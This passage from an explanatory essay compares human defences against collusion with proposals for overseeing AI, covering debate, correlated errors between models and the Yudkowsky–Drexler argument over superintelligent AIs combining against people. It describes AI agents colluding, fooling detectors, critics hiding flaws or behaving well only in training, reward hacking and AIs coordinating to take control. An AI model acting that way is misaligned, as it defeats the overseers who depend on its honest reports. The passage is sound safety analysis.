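| Both sides | 421 | 45% |

Having a lawyer made a large difference when the other side had none. When both sides had one, the employer won about as often as when neither did, but both had paid legal fees. Still, neither side could safely go without a lawyer. A lawyer typically moved the arbitrator's idea of a fair pay rise by more than two percentage points, and each point was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time. A union of ten officers therefore stood to gain at least $40,000 for about $5,000 in legal fees. The share of cases in which both sides had lawyers rose from 30 per cent in 1978 to 67 per cent in the early 1990s.

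These figures may exaggerate what lawyers achieve, since lawyers may prefer clients with strong cases. However, Ashenfelter and colleagues cite several studies in other settings that offered lawyers to randomly chosen people, and these tended to find that having a lawyer helped. Civil claims that went to arbitration in Pittsburgh followed a similar pattern. Plaintiffs won 60 per cent of what they asked for when neither side had a lawyer and 65 per cent when both did, but 24 per cent when only the defendant had one.

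In "Disputing Through Agents" (Columbia Law Review, 1994), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that lawyers can also help clients out of this trap. Two people in a lawsuit may both want to exchange documents promptly and avoid pointless motions, but neither trusts the other to do the same. They may never meet again, whereas their lawyers may face each other in many more cases and have reputations to protect. A client can make a believable promise to cooperate by hiring a lawyer known for cooperating.

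The New Jersey data slightly support the idea that lawyers can bring the two sides closer. Until 1983, employers with lawyers offered pay rises about 0.6 percentage points higher than employers without them, which narrowed the gap between the two proposals. Ashenfelter and colleagues found no such effect in later years, and no effect at any time on what the unions asked for. In those later years, most lawyers seem to have offset each other's influence.

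Repeated dealings let lawyers cooperate against their clients as well as for them. A lawyer could accept a poor settlement for one client in return for a good one for the next, or two lawyers could both stop working very hard. An outsider might not be able to tell this from honest cooperation, because both can involve the same friendly phone calls. A fair test is whether both clients would approve if they knew everything their lawyers knew. Clients can't easily apply this test, because they hire lawyers partly for knowledge they lack, and the same will be true of people who use AI negotiators. A settlement that passes the test may still hurt people outside the negotiation, such as local taxpayers who have to fund a pay rise.

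### Rewarding the first to confess

An authority that suspects a cartel can turn its members against each other, because each has evidence against the rest. *Leniency* programmes offer full or partial immunity to the first member that confesses.

Suppose two companies are fixing prices. If nobody finds out, each will earn another €50 million from the cartel, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the authorities will discover it first and fine each company €100 million. On average, the cartel is worth €20 million to each company. Without leniency, neither will confess, because a company that did would pay the fine. With leniency, a company that confesses today pays nothing and gives up the €20 million, while one that stays silent pays €100 million if its partner confesses first. Staying silent is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner confesses first is less than one in six. The policy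 can therefore break up a cartel whose members have no plans to confess, as long as each worries enough that the other will.

The reward for reporting a cartel can be large. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck makers' cartel to the European Commission, according to Idowu and colleagues. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions, based on when they came forward and how much they helped. But the cartel had already lasted for years, so the prospect of immunity had not prevented it.

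In "Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement" (American Economic Review, 2009), Nathan Miller studied the effect of leniency using twenty years of American cartel cases. After the United States strengthened its leniency policy in 1993, the number of cartels the authorities uncovered soon rose and later fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by about 62 per cent and reduced the rate at which cartels formed by about 59 per cent. These figures depend on a model of how cartels behave, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden.

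Authorities can also reward employees who report collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite American experience suggesting that paying informants a share of the fines substantially increases the number of useful tips. A company that wants to keep a cartel secret then has to worry about its own staff as well as its partners.

### Devices proposed for AI systems

Idowu and colleagues matched the main human defences against collusion with measures that developers or online marketplaces could apply to AI agents. Researchers have already tried some of these, including penalties and replacement, on AI agents in experiments. Each device also brings difficulties of its own:

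| Defence used on people | Version for AI agents | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Lower an agent's reward, take away its tools or exclude it from a market | Agents may avoid useful cooperation too |
| Immunity for the first to confess | Protect the first agent that reports collusion and hands over its logs | Agents may take turns colluding and reporting |
| Payments to informants | Give agents a bounty for exposing collusion by others | Agents may accuse competitors falsely |
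| Surveillance and surprise audits | Record messages and actions, and replay some of them under changed conditions | Agents may learn what the detectors look for |
| Sealed bids and limits on information | Hide other agents' identities and latest moves | Agents may signal through the timing of their actions |
| Rotation of staff | Change agents' partners and the models that oversee them | Only a few developers make the most capable models |

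Some of these defences also conflict. Restricting an agent's communication makes it harder for the agent to collude, but also harder for it to report collusion.

One proposal adapts leniency to software that sets prices. Suppose several pricing agents have learned to charge $10 for something that would cost $6 in a competitive market. Each keeps its price up because it predicts that the others would respond to a cut by cutting their own prices. Under a rule that Idowu and colleagues attribute to Banerjee (2023), the marketplace promises to compensate the first agent that cuts its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate. This makes cutting safe and gives every agent a reason to cut first, so the price falls to $6, in theory without the marketplace ever having to pay.

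This rule has the advantage that no agent needs to understand that it is colluding. Ordinary leniency relies on colluders knowing what they have done and being able to describe it, but an agent that learned to set high prices through trial and error may not know of anything to confess.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler precaution. A developer that chooses and can replace the AI system that reviews its product is much like a plant that hires its own auditor. A regulator or a customer could instead draw the reviewer at random from several developers' systems, pay for it from a common fund and have someone else recheck a sample of its reviews. This could have protected the waterworks council from lenient critics.

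To meet Tirole's reward condition with AI, a developer has to know the most that the inspected system could offer the inspector for silence. The developer can easily raise the reward the inspector gets in training, but if the inspector is misaligned, it might value something that nobody considered when setting that reward, such as help in avoiding retraining.

A large reward also works only if someone can check the inspector's findings. An AI system that discovers a bug can supply the input that crashes the program, and anyone can test it. But a system that judges a plan to be subtly dangerous may have only an argument to offer, and if the people who hear it cannot assess it, a large reward will encourage false alarms as much as true ones.

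## Whether opposed AI advocates protect a weaker judge

When an inspector can offer only an argument, the people who must act on it need some other way to test it. Courts do this by having someone argue the opposite. A juror who knows nothing about metal fatigue hears one engineer say that a bridge was sound and another say that it wasn't, and must decide which to believe. Some AI researchers want to supervise very capable systems the same way, by having two systems argue and a person or a weaker system decide which is right.

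### When opponents reveal the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts worked out when a judge can depend on people who all have a stake in the decision. In their model, the parties can stay silent or be vague, but they cannot lie, because the judge can verify whatever they state.

Suppose tests show that the aquifer under a town can supply 6 million litres of water a day. One company wants to build a waterworks there and hopes the council will think the figure is higher. Another wants to pipe water from a lake and hopes the council will think the figure is lower. Both companies have the test records. The aquifer company might say, truthfully, that the supply is "at least 2 million litres" and leave the councillors to guess how much more there is.

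If the councillors guess 8 million, the lake company gains by producing the records, and if they guess 4 million, the aquifer company does. At least one company has a reason to speak until the council believes the correct figure. The councillors reach that figure without knowing anything about aquifers or suspecting anyone.

Shrewd councillors could manage with one company. They would assume that a company with good records would show them, and treat vagueness as a bad sign. The aquifer company would produce its records so that nobody mistook 6 million for 5 million. But this requires the councillors to know what information the company has and what it wants. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition may be unnecessary for a shrewd judge and generally isn't enough for a naive one. A naive judge is safe if the parties' interests are so opposed that every possible mistake hurts a party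 who can correct it.

That condition is hard to meet. If both companies would earn more from a bigger plant, neither will tell the council that it has overestimated the town's water needs. If only the aquifer company has the records, the lake company may suspect an exaggeration but cannot prove it. And if a company can forge records that look real to the council, the councillors must again choose between two stories.

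Competition can even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two companies whose drugs each work well for 20 per cent of patients. Half of patients buy whichever drug looks better, while the other half buy a drug only if it will probably work for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its drug suits them.

If neither company informs patients, each sells to 25 per cent of them. If both do, each sells to 34 per cent, because some cautious patients start buying. But a company that informs patients alone sells to only 20 per cent, while its rival sells to 40 per cent, because less cautious patients who learn that one drug won't work for them try the other. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, and patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint profit,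 they would tell patients everything.

The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would gladly reveal where the other's drug fails. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to leave people less informed than collusion would, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone could reveal as much as all of them together. This is a good reason to give each AI reviewer full access to the other's work.

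Their model assumes that evidence costs nothing to gather and that nobody can bury it under useless messages. When gathering evidence takes effort, opposed advocates have another advantage, because wanting to win gives them a reason to search. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which a principal does better with two such advocates than with one neutral investigator for this reason. But attacks on an opponent can also mislead. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, by Fluet and Lanzi, models a court in which each side tries to show that the other is hiding something. Without appropriate safeguards, such attacks make the court's decisions worse.

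### Debate as a way to train AI

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea of opposed advocates into a training method. Two AI systems each answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Over many games, training adjusts the systems to win more often. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss, so neither can gain within the game by going easy on its opponent. Some critics still expect very capable debaters to collude.

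Irving and colleagues hope that this training will produce honest systems because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of their examples, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only a small part of what could be said about either place, but if each system always makes its best available point, the opponent probably could not refute a claim that survives.

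Debate can help a judge settle a question that is far too hard for the judge to work out alone, as a counting problem shows. Suppose a system claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million. The true figure is 78,498. The judge can only add and check whether a single number is prime. The system must give separate counts for the numbers below and above 500,000. These have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and the system's opponent points to it. The system then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the two disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. If the system had given true counts throughout, its opponent would have had no false count to point to.

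Unlike the companies in Milgrom and Roberts's model, debaters can lie, but each reply narrows the dispute until what remains is simple enough for the judge to verify.

Irving and colleagues show that, with enough turns, perfect debaters could lead a fast but limited judge to the right answer to any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking a single system's answer covers only *NP*, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Debate covers more because a statement must stand up to every possible reply from an opponent, and each further turn adds another such layer. The theorem assumes that debaters never overlook a winning reply and that the judge never makes a mistake at the final step.

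### Arguments too long to refute

Real debaters do overlook replies. Suppose a system argues in 100 steps that a dam is safe, and one step is false. Its opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack. If it picks a step at random, it has a 99 per cent chance of attacking a true one and looking wrong. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. The system that makes it may not know where the flaw is either.

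*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a partial answer by designing debates that the honest side can win with a modest amount of computation, even against a liar with vastly more. This protects an honest system that can find a reasonably short step-by-step argument for the truth. The dam's critic is in a different position because it knows only that someone else's argument contains an error somewhere.

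*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses that case. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each part is to be true, and the prover must then show that a particular estimate is wrong. The dam's critic could give every step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the 100 steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of being right, so the critic can reject the conclusion without finding the false step. A prover that can't locate the flaw will struggle to show that any one estimate is too low.

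The same reply can defeat an honest argument. The method's guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates hardly affect the conclusion. An argument from five independent measurements is stable if any three would be enough, but a chain of 100 steps that must all hold is not. Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find in a reasonable time, and the method rejects these. Rejection is cautious when the claim is that a dam is safe but dangerous when the claim is that the dam is about to fail.

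### How well debates have worked

The first experiment used images instead of words. Irving and colleagues trained a small program, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then had an honest player and a lying player take turns choosing the pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only to 74.4 per cent when the liar could change its claimed digit during the game.

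*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments with written debates, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Debates worked better when the debaters could read a story hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported that human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after such debates, compared with 60 per cent without any help. But when judges could see the same material as the debaters, they did not reliably do better with debate than alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't otherwise read.

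Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, without giving either copy hidden text. They assigned one copy the true statement and the other a false one. Across several versions of the experiment, 507 people acted as judges, grouped so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be defending either answer. Debate therefore helped, but guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is a weak basis for a decision such as approving a waterworks. Combining the votes of several judges, with more weight on confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate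 afterwards did not improve accuracy.

The same debates had very different effects on AI judges:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models were weaker than the debaters in general but could already answer most of the questions, so a debate could add little and could easily confuse them. The result for Gemma, a small model that really was much weaker than the debaters, is more worrying because it did no better than guessing after reading both sides' arguments.

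*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on work too hard for them. One model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, a critic said whether the answer was right, and a weaker model acted as judge. The critic could agree with the answer, whereas one of Carro and colleagues' debaters always had to defend a falsehood. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave when it heard only the first model defend the answer.

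The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judges' scores by about 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A simpler set of instructions halved the gain in one pairing. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself, but it judged the answers of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro much better with a critic's help.

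In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the work less after hearing from a critic, and took its opinion as evidence without verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory that opponents help a judge who verifies what they say. More rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique.

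These experiments used debate to judge finished answers, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed it for training. An AI system in training may learn to score well with the judge without doing the task well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that debate during training reduces this problem, compared with the usual method of having an AI judge rate one system's answers. In another 2026 experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Because debate is a zero-sum game, each debater is rewarded for beating the other, and one that finds a weakness in the judge can win without arguing for the truth.

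A judge's disadvantage may also keep growing. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. At any given gap in ability, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in every game as the other side became stronger.

### When both advocates miss the same flaw

In the cases so far, at least one debater could see the flaw. Suppose instead that the waterworks planner and its critic both learned from textbooks that overstate how quickly aquifers refill. The planner uses the textbook figure. The critic would win by finding a mistake, so it repeats the calculation carefully, but it gets the same result and reports that the plan is sound. The two systems haven't colluded, and neither is hiding anything. Larger rewards for exposing flaws won't help much, because the critic already has every reason to report the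 error but doesn't know the figure is wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to calculate the damage. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that each of two systems accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The chance that both accept the claim is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

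Suppose the planner accepts 5 per cent of false claims and the critic accepts 10 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.5 per cent of false claims get past both, so the critic catches nine of every ten that the planner accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5 per cent get past both, and the critic catches only half of those the planner accepts. In the worst case, the critic accepts every false claim the planner accepts and catches none, although it still accepts only 10 per cent of false claims overall. A council that tested each system separately could not tell these cases apart.

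Real models' errors do overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because a question may have one especially tempting wrong answer. But more accurate models' errors overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

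*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that level as similarity. It also takes into account which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

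This similarity affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

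A study of forecasting found a much higher figure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The models are old by now, and the way Spiro measured errors raises the correlation. Spiro subtracted the actual outcome from each forecast, so two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. However, all three models did tend to overestimate how often things would happen.

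Spiro also found that human forecasters had shown biases similar to the models' across five subject areas before ChatGPT existed. Five areas are too few to prove much, but models that learn from human writing could easily pick up human misconceptions. A human judge may then share the misconceptions of both advocates and find their agreement especially convincing.

An obvious precaution is to use a critic from a different company, as Microsoft did when it had Claude review GPT's drafts. Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea with 15 open-weight models from five families, inferring from the models' internal activity which claims they treated as true. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method,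 that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family, since two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes.

Adding reviewers has a similar limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges carried about as much independent information as two votes. A standard formula shows how correlated errors can produce this result. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, averaging their estimates is as accurate as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and a million to fewer than two and a half.

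Using different models as judges can still help when the judges talk to one another. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss a debate. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected false ones. The opposite was true of panels that mixed models, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven judges from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

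People can sometimes detect shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two claims that cannot both be true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In one comparison, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test could prove that at least 11 per cent were. False claims are much more common in such tests than in ordinary work, because each true claim is paired with a false one. The test misses shared mistakes when both models consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, as the planner and critic with the bad textbook would.

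All these measurements use fixed questions, but a system that is trying to get its work approved can choose what to claim, so they probably overstate how well opposed advocates protect a judge from such a system. If training rewards a planner whenever the critic and the judge accept its plan, the planner will drift towards the mistakes that they miss, even if those mistakes are rare in an average set of questions. A misaligned planner could deliberately look for such mistakes.

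The council's best protection against a shared blind spot is evidence from neither system. If it pays for a test well and measures how fast the water returns, it will discover that the textbook is wrong, although both systems had confidently endorsed the plan.

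## The argument over whether superintelligent AIs would combine against people

A test well can expose a mistake that two systems share. It gives less protection if both systems want a bad plan approved and know so much more than the engineers that they can choose a flaw no test well would find. Some researchers expect this from *superintelligent* AI, which far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. They think such systems would combine against people even if the systems' goals were quite different from one another.

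The argument needs four premises:

- Misaligned AIs would each gain more by taking control from people and dividing it up than by serving people.
- They could find terms for dividing it.
- They could trust one another to keep to those terms.
- People could not stop them.

None of this requires the AIs to like each other or to share a goal. The truck makers were rivals too.

### Paperclips and staples

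The best-known argument that superintelligent AIs would combine against people comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another and leave people out, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot join agreements that depend on doing so.

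His example of a failed check resembles the waterworks. One AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to turn the universe into staples. People ask a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the design. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. The designer does not need to know what the checker wants, because that much would help with almost any goal. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves the design.

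Yudkowsky offers a simpler version for readers who doubt that an AI could bind itself like this. The designer hides code for a new superintelligence in its design, and that superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker can see what the hidden code would do, but people can't. In both versions the designer is offering the checker a side payment. Under Tirole's rule for keeping an inspector honest, people would have to offer the checker a reward worth as much as half the universe.

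The companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses balancing in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* The page compares people to a few children who nominally rule a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, which works until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

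The same page argues that if people used rival AIs to work out how to build a superintelligence that truly serves humanity, the AIs would be most tempted to collude when the work was nearly finished, because no misaligned AI would ever get another chance at control if it succeeded. People would also most need honest criticism at that stage.

### How rival AIs might trust each other

An agreement between two AIs to divide the world would be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose each AI gets 3 units of value if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that AI gets 5 and the other gets nothing. People often escape such dilemmas because courts enforce their agreements or because they expect to deal with each other again. But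 the AIs could not rely on courts they planned to overthrow, and they may get only one attempt.

AIs could enforce a deal without a court by reading each other's code. Suppose each AI hands its decision to a short program that reads the other's program, cooperates if it finds an exact copy of itself, and otherwise betrays. Two such programs cooperate, and each AI gets 3. An AI that substituted a program that betrays would get only 1, because the other program would detect the difference and betray it too. Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space would make the match fail. A more flexible program would look for a proof that the other will cooperate, however its code is written.

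Today's AI systems are hard to read in this way. They are neural networks, made of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and Yudkowsky himself stresses that nobody knows what goes on inside them. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, doubts that code reading will matter for early cooperation between AIs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects those AIs to be so messy that they will have to study each other's behaviour with the same kinds of tools people use. An AI would also need to know that the network it had inspected was the one actually running.

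The companion website for *If Anyone Builds It* answers that AIs could redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy. Its page *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that the benefits of being certain they can trust each other would justify the effort. That may be right about AIs that are already free to rebuild themselves, but an AI still under its developer's control would have to redesign itself without anyone noticing.

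Trust might also come from reasoning alike. An AI that faces an exact copy of itself, with the same information, can expect the copy to make the same choice. Either both get 3 or both get 1, so it cooperates. *Logical decision theory* extends this to systems that are not copies. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the way it does. Its supporters argue that there are far fewer ways to reason well than badly, so superintelligences would come to think alike.

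Excellent reasoners might well agree about physics and still disagree about whether to treat their choices as linked. If one believes its choice has no effect on the other's, it betrays the other. The argument that AIs would cooperate is much stronger for copies of a single model. Developers might like to train AIs to treat even a copy as a stranger, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

Finally, the AIs could merge their goals by building a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of them. If each AI's satisfaction rises in direct proportion to its share of the universe, a successor that gives staples a weight of 0.51 and paperclips 0.49 will make only staples. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the share, so that each extra bit matters less, equal weights produce equal shares, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce shares of about 69 and 31 per cent. The AIs could probably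 avoid this problem by setting the shares directly.

Building the successor is harder. The AIs must give a new system their own goals and check that it has them, which is the alignment problem that people have not solved. They must also do this under human supervision, or seize control first and trust each other until the successor is ready. If they manage it, people are badly placed to join them. According to the website, people could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one.

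### Closing ranks without special powers

Powerful people who hate each other often cooperate against weaker ones, even though they can't read each other's minds or merge their goals. Some proponents of the argument that AIs would combine against people therefore base it on how often the AIs can talk to each other, rather than on these abilities.

Suppose the town council meets its two AI systems once a month and offers the critic a reward for exposing the planner. Between meetings, the systems exchange thousands of messages about pumps and pipes. Each learns what the other will accept, they trade small favours, and the planner finds out what the council has offered. If the planner then makes the critic a better offer, the council can't respond because it doesn't know about it. This can happen even if the critic has no loyalty to the planner, because the critic spends far more time bargaining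 with the planner than with the council.

This version has some historical support. In the late nineteenth century Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies and hoped that Britain would restrain France. In 1893 France took Siam's territory east of the Mekong. The rivalry between the two empires probably helped Siam survive, but in 1896 they agreed to leave the centre of the country independent without Siam taking part in the agreement.

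Collusion through bargaining is easier to believe than collusion between systems that reason alike. It is also easier to guard against, because bargaining needs a communication channel that people may be able to close, whereas systems that reason alike might collude without communicating.

### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, whose scheme has some AI systems propose plans and others criticise them, thinks that ordinary engineering can prevent collusion. In AI Prospects he restates an argument from an earlier technical report, listing six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it. He then gives a practical reason to choose each disruptive condition, even for a developer who has never worried about collusion:

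| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Practical reason for the disruptive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals produce better answers |
| A plot can succeed without some of the systems | One defector can ruin a plot | Varied critics catch more bad answers |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs |
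| Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Fixed models give stable results and keep no memory of earlier problems |
| All the systems know that these conditions hold | The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | Each system needs only the information relevant to its task |

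At the waterworks, these conditions would prevent the two companies' systems from trading lenient reviews. Each of a dozen critics would receive a plan with the planner's name removed. It could not contact the planner or remember the last plan it reviewed, so it could not repay an earlier favour. Engineers could also rerun a critic from a saved copy, with a few details changed, to see whether it had covered up a flaw.

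A superintelligence might deduce from very little information that other AIs exist and would like to collude. Drexler replies that it would also deduce that many of those AIs are unlike it and have the job of catching it, so it should see that collusion is risky.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree about this because they expect different kinds of advanced AI. Yudkowsky usually writes about minds that want something. Drexler writes about systems that perform tasks "at a superintelligent level", and he sees no need to build that ability into an entity with plans of its own. In his account, people would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor budgets, milestones and compliance with the law.

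### What one working arrangement would prove

Drexler argues that at least one arrangement of untrusted systems avoids collusion. He is answering people who dismiss the whole approach because they think every arrangement must fail, so a single arrangement that works would refute them. He accepts that some arrangements fail, so his claim isn't refuted by examples such as copies of one model that might collude, or systems that can talk freely on the open internet. He thinks anyone who rejects the whole approach needs an argument that applies to every arrangement, and he has not found such an argument.

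Drexler is right about the logic, but knowing that a safe arrangement exists is not enough for a developer, which also has to find one, confirm that it works and keep using it while competitors do something cheaper. Drexler also says that collusion can "readily" be avoided, which is a much stronger claim than saying it can be avoided at all. Leading models learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes, so the variety he needs may not be easy to get. Restricting AI agents' memory and internet access also makes them less useful.

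In an exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky conceded that some possible set of 20 superintelligences includes one that would betray the others. But he thought that some possible superintelligence also believes 222 + 222 = 555 without making any other mistake. He thinks the important question is which systems developers can produce with current training methods before someone builds one that destroys the world.

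He also accepted that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, and asked what those systems could do to stop much stronger ones from arriving six months later. Drexler answered that people could defend themselves by using the weaker systems to design protective technology, plan strategy and run mock attacks, and by building up large physical resources before any hostile system had them.

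Yudkowsky also objected that AIs that spy on each other must think about minds, deception and other AIs, the subjects he would least like an untrusted system to study. He thought it would be less dangerous, though still likely to fail, to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that ends the project if the system starts thinking about minds. But a system that narrow could not do the critic's work in Drexler's scheme.

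Yudkowsky asks what an AI would gain by exposing another AI, but Christiano thinks most realistic proposals don't have to rely on such an incentive. Developers can use training to search for a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. If a critic keeps quiet about flaws during training, the training process changes it until it speaks up, whatever it would have preferred. So even if AIs would like to cooperate, checks and balances fail only if training also fails to produce critics that object when it matters.

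Using AI critics to check plans could fail if a critic performs well in training because it knows it is in training, then says nothing about flaws in the one plan that matters. Yudkowsky warns that people cannot rule this out by watching behaviour, because a clever enough system can choose what they see. Drexler's conditions help by making it harder for a critic to tell the important plan from an exercise. But the difference may be impossible to hide if the important plan is for something unprecedented.

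A middle position is that collusion becomes almost certain when two very capable systems face each other without other constraints, as in a simple debate, but that careful design with a large, varied group might prevent it. Such a design can also limit what an AI can offer another in exchange for colluding. For example, a program that searches for the cheapest network of water pipes could let an AI guess where to look first, while ordinary code proves that every rejected network would cost more. A bad guess slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong, so another AI has little reason to bargain for one. This works only where ordinary code can check the answer, which it cannot do when a council needs to know whether a plan is wise.

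### Ten AIs and an informer

Suppose ten AIs run a country's power stations, ports and factories, and could plot together to take control of the country. Control is worth 100 units in total, so an equal split gives each AI 10. If the plot fails, the plotters get nothing. The government promises 5 units to the first AI that reports a plot, and each AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the government will pay. The expected value of being the first to report, if the report stops the plot, is therefore 4.5 units.

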